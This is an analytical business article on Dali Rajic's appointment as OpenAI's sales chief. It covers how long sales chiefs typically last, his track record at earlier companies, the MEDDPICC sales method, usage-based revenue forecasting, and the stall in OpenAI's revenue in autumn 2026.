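For the chief revenue officer's job alone, OpenAI has a point. Sales chiefs last barely two years on average, the shortest time of any top executive, according to Korn Ferry's *The C-Suite Executives Watching Their Backs*, which cites Harvard Business Review. That is less than half the average for marketing chiefs and less than a third of the average for chief executives. Keenan (2026), in *The Modern CRO*, puts the figure at 17 to 25 months and says that one in three sales chiefs are replaced every year. Korn Ferry recruits executives and Keenan is a sales consultant, so both benefit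 if companies worry about turnover, but their figures roughly agree.

If one in three leaves each year and the risk is the same every month, about 24% would leave within eight months. The true figure is probably lower, because most companies give a new executive some time to settle in. Still, an exit as early as Dresser's would be unlucky but not very unusual.

Two early exits in a row are harder to explain than one. Ashley Kramer joined OpenAI in May 2025 and cannot have held the title for much more than seven months before OpenAI announced Dresser. If early exits happened by chance, about 6% of companies would lose two sales chiefs in a row, each within eight months. OpenAI could be one of them, but more likely something about the company shortens the job, such as its habit of dividing responsibility for sales among several executives or the speed at which the job changes.

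The comparison also makes OpenAI's turnover look more normal than it is, because the averages include many companies that replaced a sales chief when sales were weak. Korn Ferry says boards commonly do this when growth is in trouble, but OpenAI's business revenue had just risen by 32% in a month. Early exits should be rarer among companies growing that fast. The investor behind SaaStr, a site about software start-ups, saw about ten sales chiefs leave or lose their jobs in one year across the start-ups he works with, which gives some support to OpenAI's reply. He accepts that companies sometimes outgrow their sales chief, but he called most of the ten "flame-outs" and thought the number might be a record, so he evidently did not consider it normal.

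None of these figures covers a whole leadership team. They may suggest that Dresser's exit was fairly ordinary, but not that it is ordinary to lose the executives in charge of operations, marketing, applications and sales within five months. OpenAI's claim about overall turnover is impossible to check because it has not named the companies it has in mind.

Critics also cite research on the effects of replacing a sales chief. Korn Ferry quotes work by the consultancy SBI Growth Advisory, which found that 62% of medium and large software companies that did so in the early 2020s had flat or slower revenue growth in the following financial year. Toman (2024), in *SBI Research Featured in Harvard Business Review*, drew on data from more than 150 companies that sell to other businesses and concluded that replacing the sales chief "can often hurt growth more than it helps". Stephanie Broadright,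 who recruits revenue leaders for Korn Ferry, said the change could cause deals to fall through and more employees to leave; Voss's resignation is consistent with the latter.

The 62% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Korn Ferry gives no matching figure for companies that kept their sales chief, and many software companies slowed down in those years anyway. Companies are also more likely to replace a sales chief when growth is already fading, so the slowdown may have caused the change. A company would count among the 62% even if its growth only slowed from 50% one year to 45% the next. OpenAI doubled its annualised revenue in about seven months, a pace it will struggle to keep up under any sales chief, so its growth could easily slow even if Rajic does very well.

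The tenure figures are more useful for judging how long Rajic might stay. One of Forlini's sources wondered whether he would still be there "in 12 or 18 months" or would burn out like many others at OpenAI. If one sales chief in three leaves each year, a typical one has about a 67% chance of lasting 12 months and 54% of lasting 18. Given what happened to Kramer and Dresser, Rajic's chances are probably somewhat worse.

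## Whether Rajic's record and sales method suit the selling of AI

How long Rajic stays in the job will depend partly on whether his sales method suits OpenAI's products. He developed it at companies whose customers mostly agreed to a price in advance, but many of OpenAI's customers pay for what they use.

### Career before OpenAI

Rajic comes from what is now Croatia. He moved to Germany as a baby and to the United States at 16, according to Forlini. He earned a degree in international marketing in California and later an MBA at Northwestern University. In 2006 he became a regional sales vice-president at the analytics company Verint, and in 2009 he moved to BMC Software, where he rose to area director.

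Rajic joined AppDynamics in April 2012 as vice-president of sales for the western region. The company's software monitored other companies' applications and helped engineers find out why, for example, an online checkout had slowed down. He did not run all sales at first, although Forlini writes that co-founder Jyoti Bansal hired him "to lead sales" and The Next Web reports that he ran sales from 2012. That December AppDynamics (2012) put Joe Sexton, a former head of sales at the security company McAfee, in charge of all its sales, marketing and customer success. Rajic took over North America in February 2014 and the Americas two years later, and did not become chief revenue officer until August 2016. Within months Cisco agreed to buy AppDynamics for $3.7 billion, the day before its shares were due to start trading. The deal required Rajic to stay for two years.

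In September 2019 Rajic became chief revenue officer and president of go-to-market at Zscaler, which filters companies' internet traffic for threats. He later became its chief operating officer. Zscaler's *Form 8-K* (2024) records that he resigned from that post on 29 January 2024, effective 2 February, and gives no reason. He went to Wiz, whose software finds security weaknesses in the systems that companies run in the cloud. Wiz's *The Road to $1 Billion in ARR* announced him as president and chief operating officer, tasked with taking the company to $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) and towards an IPO. Instead, Google bought Wiz for $32 billion in 2026.

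The Zscaler figures below come from its published results. The recurring-revenue figures for the other two companies are Wiz's.

| Company | Rajic's time there | Revenue when he arrived | Revenue when he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppDynamics | April 2012 to 2019 | $7 million recurring | nearly $1 billion recurring |
| Zscaler | September 2019 to February 2024 | $86.1 million a quarter | $525.0 million a quarter |
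| Wiz | 2024 to August 2026 | $350 million recurring | unclear |

### How much of the growth was his

AppDynamics' $7 million figure is plausible, because the company's revenue was only $23.6 million in the year to January 2014. The $1 billion is harder to confirm. Fortune (2016) reported the last revenue figure before the sale, $158.4 million for the nine months to October 2016, up 54% from a year earlier. About $60 million of that came in the final three months, which is $241 million annualised. To reach nearly $1 billion by September 2019, AppDynamics would have had to grow by about 60% a year, faster than before Cisco bought it. Cisco's much larger sales force could have made that possible, in which case Cisco deserves a good part of the credit.

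Even AppDynamics' audited revenue growth overstates how much its selling improved. In Rajic's first year in charge of North America, the company's revenue rose by 247%, while its billings, the amounts it invoiced, rose by 126%. Billings are the better measure of what was sold that year, because the company spread the revenue from each subscription over the length of the contract, so some of the year's revenue came from earlier deals.

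Cummings (2016), in *Notes from the AppDynamics S-1 IPO Filing*, reports that the company's sales and marketing staff grew from 157 to 485 between January 2014 and October 2016. Over the same period, the number of customers whose contracts totalled more than $1 million grew from just over 20 to more than 165. Having eight times as many large customers with three times the staff is weak evidence of greater efficiency, because the contract total covers everything a customer has ever bought. A customer that spends $400,000 every year passes $1 million in its third year without increasing its annual spending.

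AppDynamics was also growing very fast before Rajic could have made much difference. In December 2012 it said it had been growing by 300% a year "over the last few years". Its investor Greylock writes in *David Wadhwani, Jyoti Bansal, and Bhaskar Sunkara of AppDynamics* that word of the technology and of customer demand attracted Sexton, Rajic and a colleague, Jeremy Duggan, who then built the sales organisation together. Greylock had invested in the technology and might favour an explanation that credits it, but the dates support that explanation.

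Rajic's record at Zscaler is the best evidence for him, because he ran worldwide sales from the day he arrived and the company published its accounts. Zscaler (2019) reported revenue of $86.1 million for the quarter before he joined, and Zscaler (2024) reported $525.0 million for his last full quarter, or 6.1 times as much. Wiz's announcement describes this growth as both "sevenfold" and "over 700%", which would be eightfold. Sevenfold is right only if one annualises revenue from his last full quarter and compares it with revenue for the full year before he joined.

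Growth of 6.1 times in four and a half years is about 49% a year, which is a very good result because fast-growing companies normally slow down as they get larger. Zscaler had been growing at 53% when it hired Rajic, so he did not speed it up, but the company itself forecast growth of only 30% to 34% for his first year.

Other factors also helped Zscaler's sales under Rajic. The pandemic began about half a year after he arrived and sent office workers home, and Zscaler sold a way for them to reach their employers' systems securely from anywhere. Consultancies and telecoms companies that resold or installed the product already contributed more than half of revenue. The accounts don't show how much Rajic's work contributed compared with these factors.

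His departure is no better a test of his record. Zscaler (2024) reported that May that revenue in the next quarter grew 32% from a year earlier, compared with 35% in the quarter before. But most of that revenue came from contracts that customers had signed while he was there. Karaahmetovic (2024) reports that Zscaler's shares fell 2.1% in premarket trading on the first trading day after he left, and quotes analysts who called him "respected and talented" but still thought the company was "in good hands".

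Rajic's time at Wiz adds little to the evidence about his sales record. Before he started, the company had already reached $350 million in recurring revenue in under four years and counted over 40% of the Fortune 100 as customers. It is unclear how close it came to $1 billion in recurring revenue before he left.

Bansal told Forlini that if OpenAI is behind with businesses, Rajic is "definitely the guy". Bansal has hired Rajic before, so he is hardly neutral. A source with ties to Anthropic called the appointment a "coup" for OpenAI, and this praise may be more credible because Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor.

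Rajic's record is good evidence that he can enlarge a sales force quickly while a company keeps growing, but much weaker evidence that he can create demand where there is little. OpenAI already has demand, so it needs the first ability more.

The reasons Zscaler gave for hiring him also resemble OpenAI's. On the *ZS Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, told analysts that the company needed a "sales machine", that some large deals were taking longer to close, and that its many new sellers had to learn more sophisticated methods. Zscaler forecast that slightly less of the year's billings than usual would come in the first half, mainly because of the new sales chief. A few months later, management praised how fast he was building a team of sales leaders but expected improvement only the following year, according to comments quoted in the forum post *My take on Zscaler*.

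### What MEDDPICC is

Rajic's former colleagues told Forlini that he treats sales more as a science than an art. His method is MEDDPICC, a checklist of eight questions that sellers use to judge whether a large deal is likely to close. One source called him a protégé of John McMahon, who had helped create the method and worked with Rajic at BMC in the early 2010s.

The method began at PTC, a software company in Boston. According to MEDDICC's *Who Created MEDDIC?* (2026), Dick Dunkel devised it there in 1996 while working under McMahon, alongside Jack Napoli. Salesforce credits Napoli alone. The original, called MEDDIC, had six parts, according to an interview with Dunkel on the podcast Masters of MEDDICC. The eight-part version adds the paper process and the competition, so Forlini's account simplifies slightly by dating all eight parts to 1996.

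MEDDICC, which sells training in the method and so has an interest in promoting it, credits it with much of PTC's growth to $1 billion in sales. In an interview with MEDDICC, Dunkel remembered PTC as intense and "high-accountability", and attributed this to strong leaders at the top. With a demanding culture and a good product, PTC might have grown quickly using a different checklist.

An invented example shows how the method works. A bank is considering a contract worth $6 million a year for AI agents that check applications for business loans. It receives 200,000 applications a year, and OpenAI expects to charge about $30 for each one the agents check. Before counting on the deal, the seller should be able to answer a question under each heading:

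- Metrics: what will the bank gain, in numbers? Staff spend two hours on each application, at $60 an hour, so the work costs $24 million a year. If the agents halve the time, the bank saves $12 million and pays $6 million.
- Economic buyer: who can release the money? The head of lending wants the agents, but only the chief operating officer can approve more than $5 million.
- Decision criteria: how will the bank compare suppliers? It wants to test accuracy on 10,000 old loans, and it insists that customer data stay in the country.
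- Decision process: who decides, in what order and when? The bank plans a three-month trial, then a review by its risk committee, then a final decision on 10 December.
- Paper process: what legal and purchasing work follows a yes? The bank's lawyers need eight weeks to review the contract and the handling of data.
- Identify pain: what problem is bad enough to make the bank act? It is losing borrowers to a competitor that answers in two days. MEDDICC calls this part "implicate pain", which seems to mean that the seller should also make the buyer recognise what it would cost to do nothing.
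- Champion: who inside the bank has influence and will argue for the purchase when the seller is not there? The head of lending might. Whyte, the founder of MEDDICC, calls a helpful contact who has not yet proved this only a "coach".
- Competition: what else could the bank do? It could buy from Anthropic, have its own engineers build something, or keep its present staff and do nothing.

The planners then use the answers in their forecast. If 60% of similar past deals had closed when the seller had all eight answers, the planners would count 60% of $6 million, or $3.6 million. If the seller had never spoken to the chief operating officer, and only 25% of deals without a confirmed economic buyer had closed, they would count $1.5 million. Although nothing would have changed at the bank, the one missing answer would lower the forecast by $2.1 million.

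Other gaps affect when the deal closes more than whether it closes. A seller who did not know about the eight weeks of legal work might promise the deal for December. The bank cannot sign before February, however keen it is, so this quarter's forecast should exclude the deal.

This is a more reliable way to forecast than asking sellers how confident they feel, but sellers fill in the checklist themselves, and a hopeful one may count a friendly manager as a champion. A good sales manager therefore asks for proof, such as a meeting with the chief operating officer. Calculating the percentages also requires a reasonable number of similar past deals, and OpenAI has few for newer products such as ChatGPT Work.

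### Judging new sellers within months

Large deals take so long that a manager may have to decide whether to keep a new seller before that seller has closed one. Rajic's approach relies on leading indicators, early measures used to predict later sales. Forlini's examples are how many first meetings a seller has set up and how many product demonstrations they have given.

Suppose a company finds that most of its successful sellers held about 30 first meetings and gave 12 demonstrations in their first three months. Of three new sellers, Ana has held 28 meetings and given 11 demonstrations, so her manager leaves her alone. Ben has also held 28 meetings but given only two demonstrations. He can get meetings but does not interest the people he meets, so his manager might sit in on his next few calls. Carla has held eight meetings and is struggling to find prospects. If coaching does not help within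 another month or two, she will probably lose her job. "You don't hesitate, you move them out of the business," a former colleague of Rajic's told Forlini.

A sensible reason for moving quickly is that a seller usually has a list of accounts that colleagues may not approach. If the bank with the $6 million budget is on Carla's list, the company could lose the deal by being patient with her for a year.

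But the counts are easy to inflate, because sellers can book meetings with people who will never buy. They also depend on territory. A seller assigned to New York banks will get meetings more easily than one assigned to a region with few large companies. And if a company dismisses everyone with low numbers, it never finds out how many of them would have succeeded, so the indicators can look more accurate than they are.

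First meetings may be an especially poor indicator at OpenAI. A seller at a little-known software company needs skill to persuade strangers to meet. OpenAI is famous, many customers contact it themselves, and its AI agent already follows up with the promising ones, so a seller there may have a full calendar regardless of skill. The share of meetings that lead to a technical trial, or of trials that lead to regular use, would probably be more informative.

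Quick dismissals would also add to the turnover that had already tired OpenAI's sales staff. A new seller who sees colleagues leave after four months may start looking elsewhere. According to MEDDICC, PTC developed the original method partly because of attrition among its sellers, who by then numbered about 300. It is not yet known how strictly Rajic will apply his old rules. Much will depend on managers such as Brian McCarthy, whom he hired as vice-president of worldwide sales, according to Forlini.

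### When the contract does not fix the revenue

If the bank in the example signed up for a fixed subscription, OpenAI would know it had $6 million for the year. Zscaler sold in roughly this way, typically with contracts of one to three years, and it mostly invoiced customers a year in advance. If a customer was slow to roll out the service, Zscaler already had the money and had until the renewal to solve the problem.

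If the bank instead pays $30 per application, the $6 million is only an estimate, based on the 200,000 applications both sides expect. If the risk committee insists that staff recheck everything and half the loan offices stop using the agents, the agents might check only 80,000 applications, and OpenAI would earn $2.4 million. If the agents work so well that the bank uses them for mortgages too, they might check 360,000, and OpenAI would earn $10.8 million.

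The seller could have given the same eight correct answers in both cases, yet the outcomes differ by $8.4 million. That is four times the $2.1 million by which the missing economic buyer changed the forecast. The checklist mostly covers whether the bank will sign, but in this example the larger uncertainty comes after it signs.

A slow setup can also reduce first-year revenue. If the bank signs in January but its engineers take until July to connect the agents to its loan system, OpenAI earns $3 million in the first year even if usage then runs as planned.

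High usage can also cause trouble. The bank budgeted $6 million and now has a bill for $10.8 million, so its finance chief may limit how much staff can use the agents. OpenAI needs enough computing capacity for the extra work, so a forecast that is too low can hurt it too.

A minimum commitment only partly protects OpenAI. If the bank promises to spend at least $4 million, OpenAI earns $4 million in the bad case instead of $2.4 million, but the bank will probably want a discount in return. After a year of paying for much more than it used, the bank will also ask for a smaller commitment, so OpenAI may have only postponed part of the loss.

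If each customer's usage were independent of the others', these errors would largely cancel out across many customers, and OpenAI could forecast the total fairly well. Under that assumption, with 100 such banks, each equally likely to use 40% or 180% of what was expected, OpenAI would expect $660 million in total, and the actual total would fall between about $580 million and $740 million 95% of the time.

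But different customers' usage of AI models can change together. If Anthropic released a model that checked loans equally well for half the price, many of the banks could move work to it in the same month. If all 100 fell to 40%, OpenAI would earn $240 million. A price cut or a better model from OpenAI could also shift usage at every bank at once. A seller can't discover the risk of these shared changes by asking one bank better questions. Planners have to estimate it separately, with help from people who set prices and know when new models are coming.

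MEDDPICC also requires a buyer to question. OpenAI has more than two million business customers and about 1,200 commercial employees, or roughly 1,700 businesses for each employee. AppDynamics had about 1,900 customers in July 2016 and 450 people in sales and marketing, or about four customers for each. Most of OpenAI's business customers must therefore sign up with little or no help from a seller. Some large accounts probably start the same way, when a developer pays for a few API requests by credit card and the bill grows for months before anyone senior makes a decision.

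This difference is smaller than it appears from the numbers. AppDynamics also had a free version, with more than 100,000 users by the end of 2012, and its sellers could look for large customers among the companies that had tried it. Rajic has therefore worked with a product that people could adopt before speaking to a salesperson. At OpenAI, his method should be most useful with the largest customers, such as banks and governments, which have committees, lawyers and a budget holder. Its effect on total revenue depends on how much those customers spend.

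### Applying the method after the signature

A sales organisation can answer much of this criticism by asking the same questions again after the customer has signed. At the bank, OpenAI's staff could check whether the agents halve the time per application, whether the head of lending still works there, and whether the chief operating officer would approve a larger bill if usage grew.

Leading indicators may work even better for usage than for new sellers, because OpenAI can see usage every day. The agents should check about 31,000 applications in their first eight weeks. If they have checked only 12,000, the bank is heading for the 40% outcome, and OpenAI has more than ten months left in the year to find out why. A supplier that charges a fixed subscription might not look at usage until the renewal. Usage-based revenue is harder to forecast at signing, but the supplier finds out sooner if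 the forecast is wrong.

OpenAI would probably have to change how it pays its sellers to make this work. A seller who earns commission on an expected $6 million has a reason to exaggerate how much the bank will use. If part of the commission depends on actual usage, the seller has a reason to help the loan offices get started. But the seller's pay then also falls when OpenAI cuts its prices, which the seller can't control.

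Rajic has some relevant experience. According to *Zscaler names Dali Rajic as President Go-to-market and Chief Revenue Officer* (Lamandé, 2019), he was chief customer and revenue officer at AppDynamics by the time he left, and he designed and ran a process that covered customers from first contact to customer success. Zscaler also made him responsible for developing its customer-success work (Zscaler, 2019).

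AppDynamics was also good at selling more to existing customers. Cummings notes a net retention rate of 123% in 2016, meaning that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier now spent $123 on average, counting those who left or cut back. The broadcaster Sky, for example, bought about 110 of its monitoring agents (small programs that run inside a customer's software) in 2013 and another 5,425 the next year. However, Rajic ran only part of the sales organisation for most of that period. Customers like Sky also signed for the extra software they bought, which is easier to forecast than a bill that changes every month. Zscaler's net retention rate of 118% in July 2019 isn't evidence for or against Rajic, because he hadn't started there yet.

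Whyte, who promotes the method, points out that customers can now stop spending on software quickly, and suggests adding a T for trust to the checklist. This is reasonable, but it does not help planners estimate how many loan applications a bank will send to an AI agent.

The best test should come from companies that already charge largely by usage, such as Snowflake (data storage and analysis), MongoDB (databases) and Datadog (software monitoring). Snowflake often sells credits in advance but counts the revenue only as customers use them, so even a prepaid contract does not determine how much revenue it will report in a given quarter.

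Two of the three have links to Rajic's school of selling. Forlini names Dev Ittycheria of MongoDB and Dan Fougere of Datadog among the executives who come from the PTC tradition, a group the investor Shardul Shah calls the "PTC Mafia". Ittycheria also sat on AppDynamics' board while Rajic worked there. So people from this tradition have held senior jobs at successful companies with usage-based pricing, and the method evidently has some use in that setting.

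That is still weak evidence that the method makes usage predictable. Both companies had popular products and might have grown as quickly with other sales leaders. A proper test would compare sellers' forecasts of each customer's usage with the customer's actual usage a year later, both before and after the company introduced the method.

Even a good result there might not carry over fully to OpenAI. A company needs months of work to move an application off a MongoDB database, and its database usage tends to follow the number of people who use the application. Moving a task from one AI model to another is often much easier, and the models improve every few months. Rajic can probably make OpenAI better at predicting which large customers will sign and at noticing when they use less than expected. Predicting their usage a year ahead will be harder than any forecast he had to make at Zscaler.

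## How much a sales chief moves OpenAI's revenue

Since Rajic started on 24 August 2026, his visible work has mostly been hiring. OpenAI's revenue grew very fast in his first weeks and then stopped growing, but he probably had little to do with either.

### The people Rajic has hired

OpenAI hired Brian McCarthy in September as vice-president of worldwide sales, a new position. He had been president of global revenue and worldwide field operations at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and kept that title at SpaceX when it bought Cursor in August. Earlier he led enterprise sales teams at several software companies, including AppDynamics, where he reported to Rajic in 2017 and 2018, according to Forlini. OpenAI said the two would expand the sales team and speed up growth in business sales, including overseas.

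McCarthy's post is new, so McCarthy did not replace Kaylin Voss, who had run sales in the Americas. It is unclear who took over Voss's work. A worldwide head of sales usually supervises the regional heads, which would leave Rajic more time for the largest customers, planning and customer success.

One source told Forlini that Rajic had also recruited two executives from the data company Snowflake: Mark Fleming, who ran enterprise sales, and Jaime Patel, who ran enterprise sales engineering in North America. (Sales engineers are technical staff who show customers how a product would work with their systems.) Neither had replied to Forlini, so these moves are less certain than McCarthy's. The hires would make sense because Snowflake charges by usage, while Rajic has spent most of his career selling subscriptions.

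No wider reorganisation of the sales staff appears to have become public by early December.

### From $70 billion to $50 billion

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached almost $70 billion. It had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, and business revenue had more than doubled. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion. Both figures were for September and differed because OpenAI had counted the same sales in two ways.

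Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had "grossed up" the higher figure because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

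Partners would have to take a very large cut to produce a $20 billion difference. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. At that rate, OpenAI would need $125 billion of partner sales to explain the gap, far more than its total revenue. If partners kept 80%, $25 billion of sales would be enough. OpenAI would record $5 billion of that, and adding the partners' $20 billion would raise its revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion.

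So partners may keep most of the money from some of these sales, or OpenAI may leave some of the sales out, as Reuters suggests. The $70 billion may also have included something else, since Reuters' source said only that the comparison with Anthropic was the main reason for the difference. OpenAI has not published the calculation.

The $50 billion figure is the better one for following OpenAI over time, because it fits the company's other results. Growth of 70% to just under $50 billion implies about $29 billion at the end of June. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or nearly $27 billion a year, and a growing company should end a quarter somewhat above its average for that quarter. (The $29 billion is lower than the $33 billion that one gets by working backwards from the $40 billion reported in August. That $40 billion probably described August and not July.)

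### How a $10 billion quarter can mean $50 billion a year

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four quarters like that would bring in $40 billion, which seems to contradict the $50 billion. Some invented monthly figures show how both can be right:

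| Period | Revenue | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July | $2.7 billion | $32.4 billion |
| August | $3.2 billion | $38.4 billion |
| September | $4.1 billion | $49.2 billion |
| Whole quarter | $10.0 billion | $40.0 billion |

The monthly rows show one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the last row shows one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. A company that earned $3.33 billion every month would have a $10 billion quarter and annualised revenue of $40 billion by either method. The difference between $40 billion and nearly $50 billion comes entirely from growth during the quarter.

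The same effect could hide a slowdown at OpenAI. If the company in the table earned $4.1 billion in each of the next three months, its monthly revenue would not have grown since September, but its fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.3 billion, 23% more than in the third quarter.

OpenAI may calculate its annualized revenue with a more complicated method than multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. If so, part of the annualized figure is a forecast. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

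### The flat autumn

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months before and some 20% below its internal expectations.

Reports differ on what the 20% shortfall measures. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) compares the annualised figure with OpenAI's "internal outlook for the quarter". 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, makes the same comparison and attributes it to only one of the Journal's sources. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) applies the 20% to OpenAI's "quarterly performance", as if revenue for the quarter had fallen short by that much.

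The 20% almost certainly refers to annualised revenue. The quarter had a month left, so there was no final total to compare with the plan. EconoTimes probably misread the phrase about the outlook for the quarter.

A figure of $50 billion that is 20% below target implies a target of about $62.5 billion. The deadline is less clear. If it was the end of December, steady growth would have brought OpenAI to about $58 billion by the end of November, so it was about 14% behind schedule with a month left. In either case, the plan was not unusually ambitious by OpenAI's standards, because it required growth of 25% in two or three months, after growth of 70% in the previous three.

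박 reports that ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue had reached $3 billion, up from almost $1 billion in August. If part of that increase came after September, OpenAI's other revenue must have slipped for the total to stay flat.

### The case that models and prices matter more

The explanations in these reports for both the rise and the stall are mostly about products, though nobody quoted says outright that sales leaders make little difference. Bloomberg attributed the third-quarter results to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), a weaker source, lists coding agents, the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work.

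The Journal's sources blamed the flat autumn mainly on the reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini quotes one early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer. Forlini also mentions well-received models from Google and Amazon, but those came out in late November and early December, too late to explain much of the stall.

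The timing of OpenAI's growth also favours this view, because growth did not stall when the sales chief changed. Business revenue was already rising fast in July under Dresser. It kept growing into September, after Rajic had replaced her, and stopped growing in October and November, while he was still in charge of sales.

Individual customers are a useful comparison because they buy ChatGPT without a salesperson. If business revenue doubled in the third quarter to just over half of $50 billion, the rest of OpenAI's revenue must have grown by nearly half, from about $16 billion to $24 billion. A large part of the summer's growth therefore needed no sales force. In the autumn, according to 박, neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. A problem with the sales staff could explain the shortfall among businesses but not among individuals.

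OpenAI's business revenue grew about twice as fast as the rest of its revenue over the summer, and the sales staff may deserve some of the credit. But businesses also had more new products to buy, such as coding agents and ChatGPT Work, and lower API prices mostly affect businesses.

The best outside evidence on prices comes from Ramp, which handles corporate card payments and bills for American businesses. Ramp's figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) show AI spending up only 1.65% in October. A month earlier, Kharazian had warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) that cheaper models would push spending down and threaten the growth of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

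The slowdown probably started before October. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports growth of 1.5% across August and September, compared with 42% in July. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their API prices by about half while customers' usage kept rising. Because the summary is AI-written, it is a poor source for exact numbers, but these fit Kharazian's warning.

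A price cut that large can outweigh good selling. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers who each spend $1 million a year, and it halves its prices. Its sales team then signs 20 more customers of the same size and persuades every customer to use 50% more. Revenue would still fall from $100 million to $90 million. The supplier may have been right to cut its prices, since customers might otherwise have left, but anyone who judged the sales team by revenue would think it had failed.

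The slow market does not explain everything, though, because OpenAI grew quickly in August and September while spending in Ramp's sample was nearly flat. OpenAI was probably taking business from Anthropic. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, and its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so its average monthly revenue in August and September was at most about 7% above July's level. Forlini reported that in mid-September OpenAI's Astra model overtook Anthropic's Fable in business spending in Ramp's data.

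The market was about as slow in October as in September, but OpenAI stopped growing because it no longer gained on its rivals fast enough to make up for that. Disappointment with GPT-6.2 is a plausible reason, though it can only explain the weeks after that model's release. The September lead over Fable may also have been a one-off gain, as customers who wanted to switch did so and then had no reason to spend more.

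Computing capacity could, in principle, also matter more than sales. If OpenAI has no spare computers, it cannot process a new customer's requests without delaying someone else's, so signing that customer adds little revenue. But the reports on the flat autumn describe customers who chose not to spend more, and no report mentions a capacity shortage. The argument is more relevant when demand exceeds OpenAI's capacity.

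### The case for salespeople and process

OpenAI's sales team has to get even an excellent model through a bank's committees and legal review. If OpenAI handles that process badly and Anthropic handles it well, the bank may buy from Anthropic even if the bank's engineers slightly prefer OpenAI's model.

A few such customers can be worth a great deal. The top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical business, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), which used Ramp's data. The top 10% spent roughly $650. At those rates, a heavy user with 1,000 employees would have spent $7.4 million that month, while a typical company of the same size would have spent about $12,000. A supplier can afford several salespeople to win the heavy user, but the typical company spends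 too little to justify even one.

However, a company that spends heavily per employee can still be small. A start-up with ten engineers could spend $74,000 a month on API requests and be in the top 1%, and its founders would probably choose a model by testing it, without meeting a salesperson. The data are good evidence that AI spending is concentrated in a few companies, but they do not show how many of those companies buy through committees and lawyers.

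Ramp's adoption figures help the case for sales a little more. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9% of the American businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI in September. Any payment during the month counts, so a company with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $20 million. Because more than half of these businesses already pay someone for AI, OpenAI has to rely more on persuading its customers to use more, where customer-success staff do much of the work, and on winning customers from competitors, where sellers do much of it.

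The Journal's explanation for the autumn therefore leaves room for more than one cause. Customers who "haven't increased the amount they spend", in Landymore's words, may have been disappointed by a model, or may have had nobody to help them expand from a successful trial in one department to the rest of the company. Both would look the same in OpenAI's revenue, so the main reason to favour disappointment with the model is the weak spending among individuals.

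As a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI earns $26 billion a year from businesses and its sellers handle half of that, $13 billion. The half is a guess, because OpenAI does not publish the share. If a good sales chief raised this revenue by 10% within a year, OpenAI would gain $1.3 billion, or 2.6% of its total revenue. That is a lot of money for one appointment, but it would be almost impossible to see in the published totals, since in the invented quarter above, annualised revenue rose by more than $10 billion between August and September alone.

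If the same improvement were repeated every year, revenue from those accounts after four years would be 46% higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about $6 billion a year even if the accounts had not grown for any other reason. So models and prices almost certainly affect OpenAI's revenue more than its sales chief does over a few months, but the quality of the sales organisation could matter a good deal over several years, especially if competing models are similar in quality and price.

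### Why it is too early to credit or blame Rajic

Rajic arrived five weeks before the third quarter ended, and most of the quarter's revenue came from customers who had signed before he arrived. The news of McCarthy's appointment came less than two weeks before the quarter ended. Brockman took over the sales organisation in July, so he has an obvious interest in contrasting the quarter with what came before. By Blake's account, Brockman told a Journal conference on 4 November that the preceding six months had been "pretty rough". But even he could not reasonably credit the improvement to Rajic, who was absent for most of the quarter.

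October and November are also too early for a fair test. Suppose Rajic's team hired a seller on 1 October who spent two months learning the products and first met a large bank in December. If the deal took six months, the bank would sign in June 2027. If its engineers then needed three months to connect OpenAI's models to the bank's systems, the first real usage revenue would arrive in September, nearly a year after the seller started. Zscaler allowed Rajic a similar delay.

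A new sales chief can hurt sales sooner than help them. Sellers who expect new territories or commission rules may put less effort into deals that a colleague could inherit, and customers may wait to see who their new contact will be. Voss's resignation just before Rajic arrived made such disruption more likely in the Americas. It could have contributed to the weak autumn, but no source has said it did.

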